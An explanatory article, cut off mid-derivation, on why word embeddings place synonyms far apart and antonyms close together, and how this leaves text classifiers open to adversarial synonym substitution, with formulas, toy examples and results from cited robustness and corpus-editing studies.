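# Word embeddings that place semantically related words far apart, and why this weakens text classifiers against adversarial word substitution

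## How a classifier reads words, and the case of "wonderful", "topping" and "boring"

Text classification means sorting pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative, or questions into topics. A program that has learned to do this from examples first looks up each word in a table to get its vector, a list of numbers, and computes everything else from those numbers. Researchers call the table, and the space in which its vectors lie, a word embedding. Swapping a word for one with a similar vector usually makes little difference to the result, but swapping it for one with a very different vector may make a large difference, even where any English speaker would take the two words to mean the same.

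An attacker can exploit that by replacing a few words of a favourable review with synonyms and keeping the replacements that push the program towards the wrong category. The program may then label the review unfavourable, while a human reader hardly notices a change. This attack is called adversarial word substitution. It is hard to determine how much of its success comes from synonyms that lie far apart in the embedding, and the first difficulty is deciding what counts as a synonym.

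### From a review to a label

Take a very short review, "A wonderful film", and a classifier that has to choose between "positive" and "negative". Software splits the text into words, and an embedding layer looks each one up. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, write a text of $n$ words as $x = \langle w_1, \dots, w_n \rangle$. With $v(w)$ for the vector of a word $w$, the embedding layer turns the text into a list of $n$ vectors, from $v(w_1)$ to $v(w_n)$, in the order of the words. Later layers combine these vectors into one score per category, and the category with the highest score becomes the predicted label $f(x)$. Say the scores come out at 2.1 for positive and 0.3 for negative (invented numbers). Classifiers commonly turn such scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the sum, which here gives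 about 86% for positive and 14% for negative.

Yang and colleagues tested three of the many designs for the later layers. A convolutional network (CNN) detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. A bidirectional LSTM processes the text word by word in both directions, keeping a running summary. BERT, a much larger model that Google had already trained on unlabelled text, recomputes each word's vector in every layer from the words around it.

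For the CNN and the LSTM, the researchers initially filled the table with GloVe vectors, a widely used set from 2014, in a version with 300 numbers per word. GloVe vectors are static, so "topping" has the same 300 numbers in a recipe as in a comic novel. The upper layers of BERT produce contextual vectors, which differ from sentence to sentence, but BERT also starts by looking up vectors in a table, and at that stage it adds only information about position and text segment. A badly placed word therefore enters all three models at the same point, though BERT does more processing afterwards, which might use the rest of the sentence to correct it.

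### Near and far in an embedding

To say that a word is badly placed one needs a measure of distance. Give three words made-up vectors of two numbers each, so that they fit on a sheet of paper: "wonderful" at $(3, 4)$, "boring" at $(4, 3)$ and "topping" at $(-4, 3)$. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points,

$$d(a, b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}.$$

From "wonderful" to "boring" that is $\sqrt{1 + 1} \approx 1.41$; from "wonderful" to "topping" it is $\sqrt{49 + 1} \approx 7.07$.

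Cosine similarity ignores how long the vectors are and compares only their directions:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). All three vectors have length 5, so "wonderful" and "boring" have a similarity of $(12 + 12)/25 = 0.96$, while "wonderful" and "topping" have a similarity of $(-12 + 12)/25 = 0$.

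Euclidean distance and cosine similarity agree in this example, but they can disagree. A fourth word at $(6, 8)$ would have a cosine similarity of 1 with "wonderful" and still lie 5 units away from it. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the disagreement, because then $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos$, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order.

A Euclidean distance is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the embedding. Yang and colleagues give the average distance between words as 8.54 in the GloVe vectors they started from and 1.48 in BERT's embedding table. Two words 2 units apart would be close neighbours in GloVe but further apart than average in BERT.

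But distance is a single number, while words can be related in several ways. Synonyms can replace each other in a sentence without changing its meaning. Opposites such as "fast" and "slow" have nearly everything in common (both describe speed, and both apply to cars and readers), but one means high speed and the other low. Other words, such as "pizza" and "topping", often come up together, but nobody would put one in place of the other. A survey of attacks, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), notes that the words close together in an embedding such as GloVe include real synonyms, opposites like "east" and "west", and words for similar concepts with different meanings. GloVe learns its vectors from the contexts in which words occur, and "fast" and "slow" occur in much the same contexts.

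### "Wonderful", "topping" and "boring"

The made-up coordinates above put "wonderful" far from its synonym "topping" and right beside its opposite, "boring". The three words are a good illustration, partly because "topping" is such an awkward synonym.

Dictionary.com defines the adjective *topping* as "excellent; wonderful" and marks that meaning as chiefly British and informal. Merriam-Webster also gives "excellent", again as chiefly British, but lists the noun first, meaning a garnish, such as a sauce, bread crumbs or whipped cream, that goes on top of food. Green's Dictionary of Slang quotes uses of the adjective from Dryden to Wodehouse, but describes its use since 1900 as "either ironic or consciously archaic". In 1953 Lord Russell of Liverpool was already recalling it in the *Daily Telegraph* as a word from his schooldays.

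Merriam-Webster's entry for the adjective "topping" includes two recent examples that software compiled from online sources. One is about a squash casserole with a crunchy topping, and the other is about a yogurt parfait with a choice of granola or cookie crumbs. Neither uses the word to mean "excellent". This mismatch matters little in a dictionary, but an embedding is learned from the same general kind of text, which contains little that would place "topping" near "wonderful".

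In a film review, "wonderful" and "boring" express opposite opinions but fit the same phrases, such as "a wonderful film" and "a boring film". Strictly, though, "boring" is the opposite of "interesting", and "awful" may be a more obvious opposite of "wonderful".

An embedding laid out like the toy example therefore contains two errors. The synonym "topping" lies far from "wonderful", so a classifier may respond quite differently to "a topping film" and "a wonderful film", although both express the same opinion. The opposite "boring" lies close to "wonderful", so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for praise and for complaint. They have to separate the two using a small difference, and the classifier may barely respond to the change in meaning.

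Still, the position of "topping" is not entirely an error. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* points out that an embedding has a single point for each word, while many words occur in a range of contexts. If nearly every written use of "topping" refers to food, then a point near "sauce" is the best place for it, though it misrepresents the word for the few people who still use it as Wodehouse did, to mean "wonderful". Whether the two words count as synonyms also depends on the reference work. HyperDic, an online dictionary, lists only "top-flight" and "top-hole" as synonyms of the adjective, so a list of permitted replacements compiled from that page would not allow "wonderful" to be exchanged for "topping".

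### Substitution as an attack

Such lists are where the formal definition of the attack begins. For each word $w$ there is a synonym set $S(w)$, the list of words that count as acceptable replacements. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a comparison of defences, states plainly that the adversary chooses these sets, for instance by building them from word embeddings. Yang and colleagues put at most $k$ words into $S(w)$, the nearest ones within a Euclidean distance $\delta$, and set $k = 8$ and $\delta = 0.5$. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) uses the same radius and defines the set without the cap of eight:

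$$S(w, \delta) = \{ \hat{w} \in \mathcal{D} : \lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert_2 \le \delta \},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dictionary and $w$ and $\hat{w}$ stand for the vectors of the two words.

The synonym sets come from a different embedding than the one the classifier uses, so a word and its replacement can be close together in the first and far apart in the second. Both papers measure the 0.5 in counter-fitted vectors, which are GloVe vectors adjusted after training so that listed synonyms lie close together and listed antonyms far apart. The classifier under attack has its own embedding, usually without this adjustment. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* explains that the adjustment is needed because plain GloVe treats antonyms as similar words. An attacker who took neighbours straight from plain GloVe would risk replacing "wonderful" with "boring" and counting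 the changed label as a success.

Now let $x$ be a text that the classifier labels correctly, so that $f(x) = y$, the true label. An adversarial example is a text $x' = \langle w'_1, \dots, w'_n \rangle$ with

$$w'_i \in S(w_i) \cup \{w_i\} \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad f(x') \neq f(x) = y, \qquad R(x, x') < \epsilon.$$

In words: the attacker may leave each word alone or replace it from its synonym set, the label has to change, and the share of replaced words has to stay below a small limit $\epsilon$. That share is

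$$R(x, x') = \frac{\text{number of changed positions}}{n},$$

where $n$ is again the length of the text in words. Ten replacements in a review of 200 words give 0.05. One replacement in "A wonderful film" already gives a third, so the attack suits longer texts, where there is also far more to choose from. If only ten words of a review have eight permitted synonyms each, those ten positions allow $9^{10}$ combinations, about 3.5 billion, including the one that changes nothing.

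These conditions don't refer to meaning. $R$ treats replacing "wonderful" with "marvellous" and replacing it with "boring" as equally small changes, because each alters one position. Only the synonym sets support the assumption that the review still expresses the same opinion. If a set contains a word's opposite, the formula will accept a text as an adversarial example even though the classifier was right to change its label.

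Attackers can also alter a text by misspelling words or rephrasing whole sentences, but a spell checker easily undoes misspellings, and rephrasing makes it hard to preserve the meaning. Yang and colleagues say synonym substitution has become the most widely adopted approach because of these drawbacks, and because it often succeeds while keeping the grammar and, supposedly, the meaning.

### Accuracy, clean and under attack

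Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after a given attack has tried to change its predictions. A text that the classifier mislabels before the attack counts as wrong in both measures, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same texts.

The figure also depends on how much the attacker can see. With the most access, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients and can calculate which way to move a vector to do damage. More often, researchers let the attack see only the output scores or probabilities. It tries a replacement, checks whether the probability of the correct category fell or rose, and uses the result to choose its next step. *SSPAttack*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, uses the hard-label setting, the most restrictive of the usual ones, where the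 attacker learns only the predicted label. A replacement that lowers the probability of "positive" from 86% to 55% then looks the same to the attacker as one that has no effect.

Yang and colleagues tested undefended networks on three collections of text: IMDB (film reviews, two labels), Yelp-5 (reviews, five labels) and Yahoo! Answers (ten topics). They measured clean accuracy on the full test sets, which hold 25,000 texts for IMDB and 50,000 for each of the others. Because attacks on text are slow, they attacked a random sample of 1,000 texts from each test set. The PWWS attack chooses replacements partly by how much they change the output probability, GA and PSO search with a population of candidate texts, and HLA uses only the predicted labels. All figures are percentages.

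| Test set | Network | Clean | PWWS | GA | PSO | HLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 89.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 17.7 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| Yelp-5 | CNN | 62.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Yelp-5 | LSTM | 64.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 72.6 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 74.7 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 10.4 |

On IMDB, the CNN classifies only six reviews in a thousand correctly under PWWS, while random guessing would get about five hundred right. Accuracy can fall this far below chance because the attack searches each review separately, and one success among millions of candidate rewordings is enough to count as an error. Hiding the classifier's scores from the attacker helps somewhat on IMDB, as the HLA column shows. It makes almost no difference on the other two collections, where the attack that sees only labels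 does about as well as PWWS.

These figures can only overstate a classifier's robustness, because an attack may miss a damaging combination of substitutions. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by measuring the share of test texts for which the classifier's label is proven to stay correct under every allowed substitution. Both measures still depend on the quality of the synonym sets, because they allow every substitution on the list, including poor synonyms.

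### The claim about representations

Yang and colleagues attribute the severe failures of undefended classifiers to dissimilar representations of similar texts, which is why their training method moves synonyms closer together. The altered review differs from the original only in a few words, each replaced by a listed synonym, but the two reviews end up far apart in the embedding. The later layers therefore start from very different numbers and arrive at different labels.

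That is two claims, one about geometry and one about cause. The first is that the replacements attacks use lie far from the original words in the classifier's own embedding, which anyone with the vectors can check with the distance formula. The second, that this distance causes the errors, is harder to establish. If it is true, the substitutions that change a label should tend to be those between distant words, and moving synonyms together while leaving the rest of the classifier unchanged should stop many of them from working. But a classifier can also fail when all its synonyms are close together, if its later layers are so sensitive that a small change in a vector changes the label. The drop from 89.7% to 0.6% is consistent with either cause.

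## Why vectors learned from word contexts misplace meanings

GloVe and word2vec, two widely used sources of static vectors, learn from plain text. A program goes through a large collection of text (a corpus), tracks which words occur near each other, and looks for vectors that reproduce those patterns. It uses no dictionary, thesaurus or labels such as "positive". The linguist J. R. Firth described the underlying idea in 1957, when he wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" (quoted in *Word Embeddings through Hellinger PCA*, Lebret and Collobert, 2013).

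Learning vectors from word contexts usually places related words near each other. But synonyms can end up far apart if they appear in different contexts, and opposites can end up close together if they appear in similar ones.

### What the training aims at

GloVe starts from counts. For a word $w$ and a context word $c$, let $X_{wc}$ be the number of times the two occur near each other in the corpus. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, a study of how edits to a corpus change an embedding, spell out the counting rule: two words $d$ places apart add $1/d$ to the count, and words further apart than a fixed window add nothing. Each word then gets two vectors, $a_w$ for when it is the word in question and $b_w$ for when it is part of another word's context, as well as two single numbers, $\beta_w$ and $\gamma_w$, that largely absorb how common it is. Training adjusts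 all of these to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{w,c} g(X_{wc}) \left( a_w \cdot b_c + \beta_w + \gamma_c - \log X_{wc} \right)^2 .$$

The function $g$ gives less weight to pairs that rarely occur together. The only information the formula uses about a word $w$ is its row of counts. If two words have the same row, their vectors are solutions to the same optimisation problem, so the optimiser finds nearly the same vector for both, even if they never occur together.

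Skip-gram, one of the word2vec methods, predicts where GloVe counts. *Closed Form Word Embedding Alignment* (2018) gives its objective for a corpus of $T$ words as maximising

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \; \sum_{-m \le j \le m,\; j \ne 0} \log P(w_{t+j} \mid w_t),$$

the average log-probability of the words up to $m$ places before and after each word. This looks quite different from GloVe, but the two are close relatives. In the usual version of skip-gram, training contrasts each real pair of words with $k$ random ones. *Linking GloVe with word2vec* (2014) derives the ideal solution for that version,

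$$a_w \cdot b_c = \log \frac{X_{wc} \, N}{X_w \, X_c} - \log k,$$

where $X_w$ and $X_c$ are the total counts of the two words and $N$ is the total for the corpus. The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair. It is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would have it, and negative if they do so less often. Real vectors have a few hundred numbers each and can only approximate this solution, but it is again a function of co-occurrence counts and nothing else.

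Word2vec keeps only $a_w$ as the finished vector, while GloVe adds the two together, $v(w) = a_w + b_w$. The choice matters for what "close" means. Multiplying out the GloVe vectors of two words $u$ and $w$ gives

$$v(u) \cdot v(w) = (a_u \cdot b_w + b_u \cdot a_w) + (a_u \cdot a_w + b_u \cdot b_w).$$

The first bracket is large for words that occur next to each other, such as "polar" and "bear". The second appears to be large for words that occur in similar contexts, whether or not they occur together. Schuster and colleagues give the example of "horrible" and "terrible", which writers seldom use side by side. When all words are ranked by their PMI with "horrible", "terrible" comes 3,675th. Yet in a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia, it is among the three nearest neighbours of "horrible", with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Context-based training can therefore place synonyms very well, at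 least when both are common words that people use in the same way.

### A table of company

An invented corpus shows how such a rule works for "wonderful", "boring" and "topping". Each of the three occurs a hundred times near one of five context words.

| | film | plot | acting | pizza | cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 40 | 20 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| boring | 45 | 25 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| topping | 2 | 1 | 1 | 56 | 40 |

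The rows themselves can serve as vectors of five numbers. For "wonderful" and "boring" the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{40 \cdot 45 + 20 \cdot 25 + 30 \cdot 25 + 6 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 2}{\sqrt{2952} \, \sqrt{3288}} \approx 0.99.$$

For "wonderful" and "topping" the same calculation gives 0.17, and for "boring" and "topping" 0.10.

Raw counts overstate the influence of common context words, so both training methods correct for frequency, as does the PMI version of the table. "Film" accounts for 87 of the 300 co-occurrences, so "wonderful" would occur near it 29 times by chance. The actual count is 40, so the entry becomes $\ln(40/29) \approx 0.32$. "Wonderful" occurs near "pizza" less often than expected by chance, which makes that entry negative, and a common simplification replaces negative entries with 0. After this correction, "wonderful" and "boring" still have a similarity of 0.90, while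 "topping" has a similarity of exactly 0 with both.

The arithmetic reproduces the bad layout even though the counts are correct. GloVe and skip-gram would compress a table with hundreds of thousands of rows and columns into a few hundred numbers per word, but they would have no information about these three words beyond what is in that table.

### Moving a word by editing the text

Schuster and colleagues tested this mechanism directly, and at a much larger scale than the five-column table, by changing a corpus and observing how the word vectors moved. They drew 100 random word pairs from Wikipedia's 100,000 most common words and tried to make the first word of each pair (the source) a close neighbour of the second (the target). For each pair, they computed which co-occurrences the source word lacked, wrote at most 1,250 short word sequences that supplied them, and retrained the embedding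 on Wikipedia with the sequences added.

Some sequences contained only the source and the target, so that the two would occur together. Others surrounded the source with ten words that usually appear near the target. The researchers also ran versions of the attack that aimed at only one of these effects. The table gives the source word's median rank among the target's neighbours, where 1 is the nearest.

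| Aim of the added text | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Wikipedia) | 192,073 | 182,550 |
| Source and target occur together | 3 | 1,079 |
| Source and target keep the same company | 4 | 37 |
| Both | 2 | 69 |

Before the edits, the typical source word ranked about halfway down a list of 400,000 words ordered by closeness to the target. Afterwards it ranked near the top, and under the combined attack on GloVe, 72 of the 100 source words were among the target's ten nearest neighbours. The difference between the GloVe and skip-gram results is also consistent with their formulas. GloVe adds context vectors to its final word vectors, which brings words that appear next to each other closer together. Skip-gram discards the context vectors, so similarity depends much more on whether two words appear in the same contexts.

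Because the researchers changed the text and kept the training method fixed, their result is good evidence that co-occurrence causes closeness, which a correlation could not have shown. It is weaker evidence that co-occurrence accounts for every distance in an embedding. Across 250,000 ordinary word pairs, the best of their count-based formulas correlated at 0.56 with GloVe similarities and 0.47 with skip-gram similarities. They also note that a word's neighbour ranks change between training runs, and that very rare words sometimes appear as close neighbours of words they are only loosely related to.

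Rare words are also easy to move. In another experiment, the researchers appended made-up strings of letters to résumés and tried to make each string the nearest neighbour of a job term such as "iOS". A few hundred added sequences achieved this for more than half of the strings in GloVe, and 700 did so for nearly all. A few hundred sentences using "topping" as praise, as Wodehouse did, would presumably move that word closer to other words of praise if recipes using it did not outnumber them.

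### Opposites fill the same slots

Antonyms such as "wonderful" and "boring" usually belong to the same part of speech and describe the same property of the same things, so they share most of their contexts. In *Encoding Sentiment Information into Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, Ye, Li and Baldwin (2018) treat the closeness of antonyms as a general feature of vector spaces and cite work on skip-gram, GloVe and several older methods.

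Some context words do appear more often near one word than near its opposite. Suppose the invented corpus also contained "loved", 12 times near "wonderful" and once near "boring", and "asleep", 12 times near "boring" and never near "wonderful". The similarity of the two raw rows would fall from 0.99 to 0.95. Such informative words are few compared with the neutral ones, and neither training objective weights words by how well they indicate sentiment.

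Yu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Refining Word Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis*, measured how often word embeddings place words of opposite sentiment close together. They used a lexicon of 13,915 words that people had rated from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), with 5 as neutral. For each word, they found the ten most similar words in the lexicon and took the share on the other side of neutral as its error rate. The ten neighbours of "good" (7.89) include "great", "excellent" and "wonderful", but also "bad" (3.24) and "lousy" (3.14), so its error rate is 20%. The average across the lexicon was 24.3% for word2vec and 24.0% for GloVe.

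Roughly one neighbour in four has the opposite polarity, which is a high proportion for a sentiment classifier. But if the lexicon were evenly divided between positive and negative words, random neighbours would have the opposite polarity half the time, so contexts evidently carry a good deal of information about sentiment. The measure also slightly overstates the problem, because it counts a word rated 4.9 and a word rated 5.1 as opposites although both are practically neutral.

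Yu and colleagues then used the ratings to shift the vectors, moving each word closer to neighbours with similar ratings. This removed two-fifths of the opposite-polarity neighbours, cutting their share to about 14%. Accuracy in classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative rose modestly, by an average of 1.7 percentage points for word2vec and 1.5 for GloVe across four kinds of classifier. The later layers of a classifier can apparently learn to separate "good" from "bad" even when their vectors are close together, at least on text that nobody has tampered with.

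Tests of embeddings have not always revealed the problem. WordSim-353, a long-established benchmark, has 353 pairs of common words that people rated for relatedness. SimLex-999 has 999 pairs rated for similarity alone. An embedding that puts "topping" next to "pizza", or "slow" next to "fast", can therefore do well on WordSim-353 and badly on SimLex-999. For both benchmarks, researchers usually report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the embedding ranks the pairs in the same order as the human raters and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

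*FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) reports a respectable score of 0.67 on WordSim-353 for a skip-gram embedding trained on an extract from Wikipedia, but that score can't show whether the embedding distinguishes synonyms from opposites. Ye and colleagues report that PARAGRAM vectors, once counter-fitted, reached the second-highest score of the time on SimLex-999. Both PARAGRAM and counter-fitting use more than word contexts, since PARAGRAM learns from pairs of paraphrases and counter-fitting uses lists of synonyms and antonyms.

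### One vector for every sense

The closeness of opposites explains why "boring" is near "wonderful", but not why "topping" is so far from it. "Topping" can be used in the same contexts as "wonderful" when it means "excellent", as it does in Wodehouse. But it can also mean a garnish, and the contexts of both senses are counted in the same row, so both senses share one vector.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what happens in that case. Imagine that someone goes through the corpus and marks every occurrence of a word with its sense, so that training produces separate vectors $v_{s_1}$ and $v_{s_2}$ for two senses. The vector of the unmarked word should then be approximately

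$$v_w \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1 + f_2} \, v_{s_1} + \frac{f_2}{f_1 + f_2} \, v_{s_2},$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of times each sense occurs.

The proof assumes that a writer has a topic at each point in the text, represented by a vector, and is more likely to use words whose vectors point in a similar direction. Under this model, you can recover a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around each occurrence, averaging those results over all occurrences, and applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word. The word's vector is therefore an average of the vectors its separate senses would have, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If 99% of the occurrences of "topping" concern food, the food sense gets 99% of the weight.

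The effect on similarity is easy to calculate when the two senses have vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. If a share $p$ of the occurrences has the sense in question, the cosine similarity between the word's vector and that sense is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}}.$$

When the two senses are equally common, the similarity is 0.71, so each sense remains fairly close to the word's vector. The similarity drops to 0.11 with $p = 0.1$ and to 0.01 with $p = 0.01$. A minority sense can therefore have almost no effect on the word's position even when it is not very rare.

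Writers do not follow the model exactly, so Arora and colleagues tested the formula on real embeddings. They created artificial ambiguous words by replacing both words in each of several unrelated pairs with a single new token, then retrained the embeddings. Because they had the original words' vectors from the unaltered corpus, they could compare the vector the formula predicted for each new token with the one GloVe learned. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.91 with either 10 or 1,000 pairs. It was still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

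They had no corpus with the senses of naturally ambiguous words marked, so they built a stand-in for each sense from the definitions and example sentences in WordNet, a lexical database. If the formula holds, a word's vector should lie near the subspace that its sense vectors span. The average cosine between the two was 0.72 for GloVe and 0.73 for skip-gram, far higher than for a random 300-dimensional vector. The agreement is weaker than for the artificial words, but a paragraph of dictionary text is only a rough substitute for thousands of real contexts.

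A weighted sum still contains its parts, and Arora and colleagues extracted separate components for clothing, drawn matches and cables from the vector for "tie". A classifier might in principle pick out the relevant sense in a similar way. But the researchers allowed at most five components per word, because higher limits often brought in components that matched no sense. Small components cannot be told apart from noise, and the complimentary sense of "topping" would probably be one of these small components.

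Many ordinary substitutions involve words with more than one meaning. "Picture" is a fair synonym for "film" in a review, but its vector also has to represent paintings and photographs. A thesaurus matches the two words on the sense they share, whereas the distance between their vectors reflects all the senses of each spelling.

### Rare words settle in a different region

Even a word with only one meaning can be misplaced because it is rare. Gong and colleagues examined two embeddings, one trained with word2vec on Google News and one taken from an English-to-German translation model. They called the most frequent 20% of words in each vocabulary popular and the other 80% rare. In both embeddings, more than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, and the two groups occupied different regions in two-dimensional projections.

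A neighbour drawn at random would be rare 80% of the time under this definition, so the 90% is less dramatic than it sounds. Individual words show the problem more clearly. The nearest neighbours of "peking" were "multicellular", "epigenetic" and "quickest", while "beijing" ranked 30,938th. For "accepts", "accepted" ranked 21,109th and "accept" 30,612th, and for "dairy", "milk" ranked 10,165th. Popular words did much better. "Pretty" was the nearest neighbour of "quite", and "often" came third for "always". Gong and colleagues attribute the "peking" example to word2vec, but the published neighbour lists include German words, so these rankings evidently come from the translation model, whose vocabulary has about 37,000 entries. The researchers also chose the expected neighbours by hand, so these cases show how bad the placement can get but don't measure how often that happens.

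They attribute this to the training process. All vectors start near the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero, and training moves a word's vector a little each time the word appears in the corpus. Popular words appear constantly, and in word2vec their vectors travelled on average twice as far as those of rare words. By the end of training, the vectors of popular words were well away from the origin, while those of rare words were still near it.

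This alone puts a lower limit on some distances. For any two vectors,

$$d(a, b) \ge \bigl| \, \lVert a \rVert - \lVert b \rVert \, \bigr|,$$

so a popular word with a vector of length 5 and a rare synonym with a vector of length 1 are at least 4 units apart, even if they point in exactly the same direction. Cosine similarity would not register this gap. Gong and colleagues mainly used that measure, however, and still found the wrong neighbours, so the directions must be off too. Presumably a vector that has had few updates still points partly in its random starting direction.

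The FRAGE method trains a second small network to predict from a word's vector whether the word is popular or rare, while training the embedding to make that prediction fail. This mixes the vectors of popular and rare words. On a benchmark of rare words, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.58. On WordSim-353, which contains common words, it rose less, from 0.67 to 0.69. Accuracy on IMDB film reviews rose from 92.4% to 93.1%.

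Gong and colleagues warn that exchanging a popular word for a rare alternative, or the reverse, might change the label a text classifier assigns. They did not test such exchanges, and their classification results are for unaltered texts. But their finding is relevant to synonyms, because lists of synonyms contain many pairs in which one word is much rarer than the other.

Word frequency also affects contextual vectors. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that in a multilingual version of BERT, English, Spanish and Arabic words of similar frequency form clusters, with rare words near the origin and frequent words far from it. The order is reversed in the English BERT, so the pattern can't be explained only by rare words' vectors staying near their starting point. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) reports that a word's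 frequency in the training data also distorts its similarity to other words.

### Training on labels moves only the words in the labelled texts

So far all the misplacements arise before the classifier has seen a single labelled review. Training the classifier can add more. Many classifiers treat the table of vectors as one more layer to adjust, and Lebret and Collobert describe the procedure for film reviews: they fill the table with existing vectors and then let training on the labels change them. After each batch of texts, the vector of a word $w$ changes according to

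$$v(w) \leftarrow v(w) - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial v(w)},$$

where $L$ measures how wrong the predictions were and $\eta$ is a small step size. If $w$ does not occur in the batch, changing its vector would not alter $L$, so the derivative is zero and the vector stays put. (Some training programs also shrink all vectors slightly at each step, which is a separate effect.) Over the whole of training, a common word like "wonderful" takes thousands of steps, a rare one takes a few, and a word that is missing from the labelled texts takes none.

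Training a classifier on labelled reviews can separate synonyms whose vectors started close together. Suppose "wonderful" starts at $(3, 4)$ and "splendid" at $(3, 5)$, a distance of 1. If training moves "wonderful" to $(1, 7)$ because that makes positive reviews easier to recognise, but leaves "splendid" in place because it never occurs in the labelled reviews, the distance grows to $\sqrt{4 + 4} \approx 2.83$. The classifier's later layers learn to associate vectors near $(1, 7)$ with praise, and "splendid" is not among them.

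*Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces* (Madhyastha, Bansal and colleagues, 2015) measured the effect of such unadjusted vectors on a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, rather than on a text classifier. The parser started from GloVe vectors and adjusted them while learning from newspaper text. On five kinds of web text, between 7% and 11% of the test vocabulary had not occurred in that training data, so the vectors for those words had not been adjusted. The researchers trained a small network on the adjusted words to predict a word's new vector from its old one, then applied it to the unadjusted words. In sentences containing at least one such word, the share of words that the parser attached correctly rose from 82.1% to 83.2% on average. The gain was small but consistent across all five kinds of text, and it came only from changing the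 vectors, since the rest of the parser stayed the same.

The same paper adds that training does move the vectors of words that occur only a few times in the labelled data, but may fit them too closely to those few examples. If "topping" appeared in three reviews and all three happened to be negative, its vector would move towards those of words used in complaints.

Studies of text classification report a similar problem, although they do not measure the distances between synonyms. *Few-shot Text Classification with Distributional Signatures* (2019) tested classifiers on categories absent from their training data. On Amazon reviews, 60.9% of the vocabulary in the test categories did not appear in the training categories, and nearly all models did worse when training changed the word vectors. The paper's explanation is that these changes destroy the original geometry for words outside the training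 vocabulary. *Updating Pre-trained Word Vectors and Text Classifiers using Monolingual Alignment* (2019) describes the same discrepancy when an existing embedding is trained further on new text, and proposes a remedy that moves every vector. The method trains a separate embedding on the new text, aligns the old one with it using the words they share, and averages the two.

A simpler remedy is to keep the vectors fixed while the classifier trains. Ye and colleagues compared fixed and adjustable vectors in a convolutional network on four sets of short texts. On one collection of film-review sentences, accuracy was 78.2% with fixed vectors and 78.9% when the vectors trained with the rest of the network. On another, it was 82.5% either way. Fixing the vectors would therefore have reduced accuracy on unaltered text little or not at all in these two cases, and no synonyms would have drifted apart.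 But "good" would also have stayed as close to "bad" as it was in the original embedding, and labelled reviews are one of the few sources of information that can separate them. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, 18.5% of neighbours had opposite polarity in an embedding trained partly on sentiment labels, against 24% in the purely context-based ones.

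## How the distance between two words changes a prediction

Replacing "wonderful" with "topping" changes a classifier's prediction only if it moves the score far enough toward a different label. Calculus relates this movement to the distance between the two words' vectors, and shows why a classifier is more vulnerable when synonyms are far apart and opposites are close together than when only one of these is true.

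### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Suppose a classifier takes one word as input, represented by a vector of two numbers, and computes the score $s = 2x - 3$, where $x$ is the first number. It predicts "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" if it is below. The formula and the coordinates in the table are invented, and the coordinates differ from those in the earlier toy embedding to keep the arithmetic simple.

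| Word | Vector | Score | Label | Distance from "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | (2, 1) | +1 | positive | 0 |
| boring | (1, 1) | −1 | negative | 1 |
| topping | (−1, 4) | −5 | negative | 4.24 |

The classifier labels "wonderful" and "boring" correctly, but replacing "wonderful" with its synonym flips the label and gives a lower score than "boring". With two categories, we can treat $s$ as the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative", so the margin for "wonderful" is 1.

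### The gradient estimate

The gradient of the score, written $\nabla s$, lists how fast the score rises per unit of each coordinate. Here it is $(2, 0)$, because the score rises by 2 for every unit of the first number and ignores the second. When a word $w$ gives way to $w'$, the score changes by approximately

$$s(v(w')) - s(v(w)) \approx \nabla s \cdot \bigl( v(w') - v(w) \bigr).$$

The vector for "topping" minus the vector for "wonderful" is $(-3, 3)$, so the estimated change in score is $2 \cdot (-3) + 0 \cdot 3 = -6$, exactly the drop from +1 to −5. The estimate is exact because this score has the same slope everywhere. In a real network the slope varies, and the estimate usually gets worse as the distance between the words grows. It is therefore usually less accurate for distant synonyms, which are the ones of most interest here.

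One can also write the right-hand side as

$$\lVert \nabla s \rVert \cdot d(w, w') \cdot \cos\theta,$$

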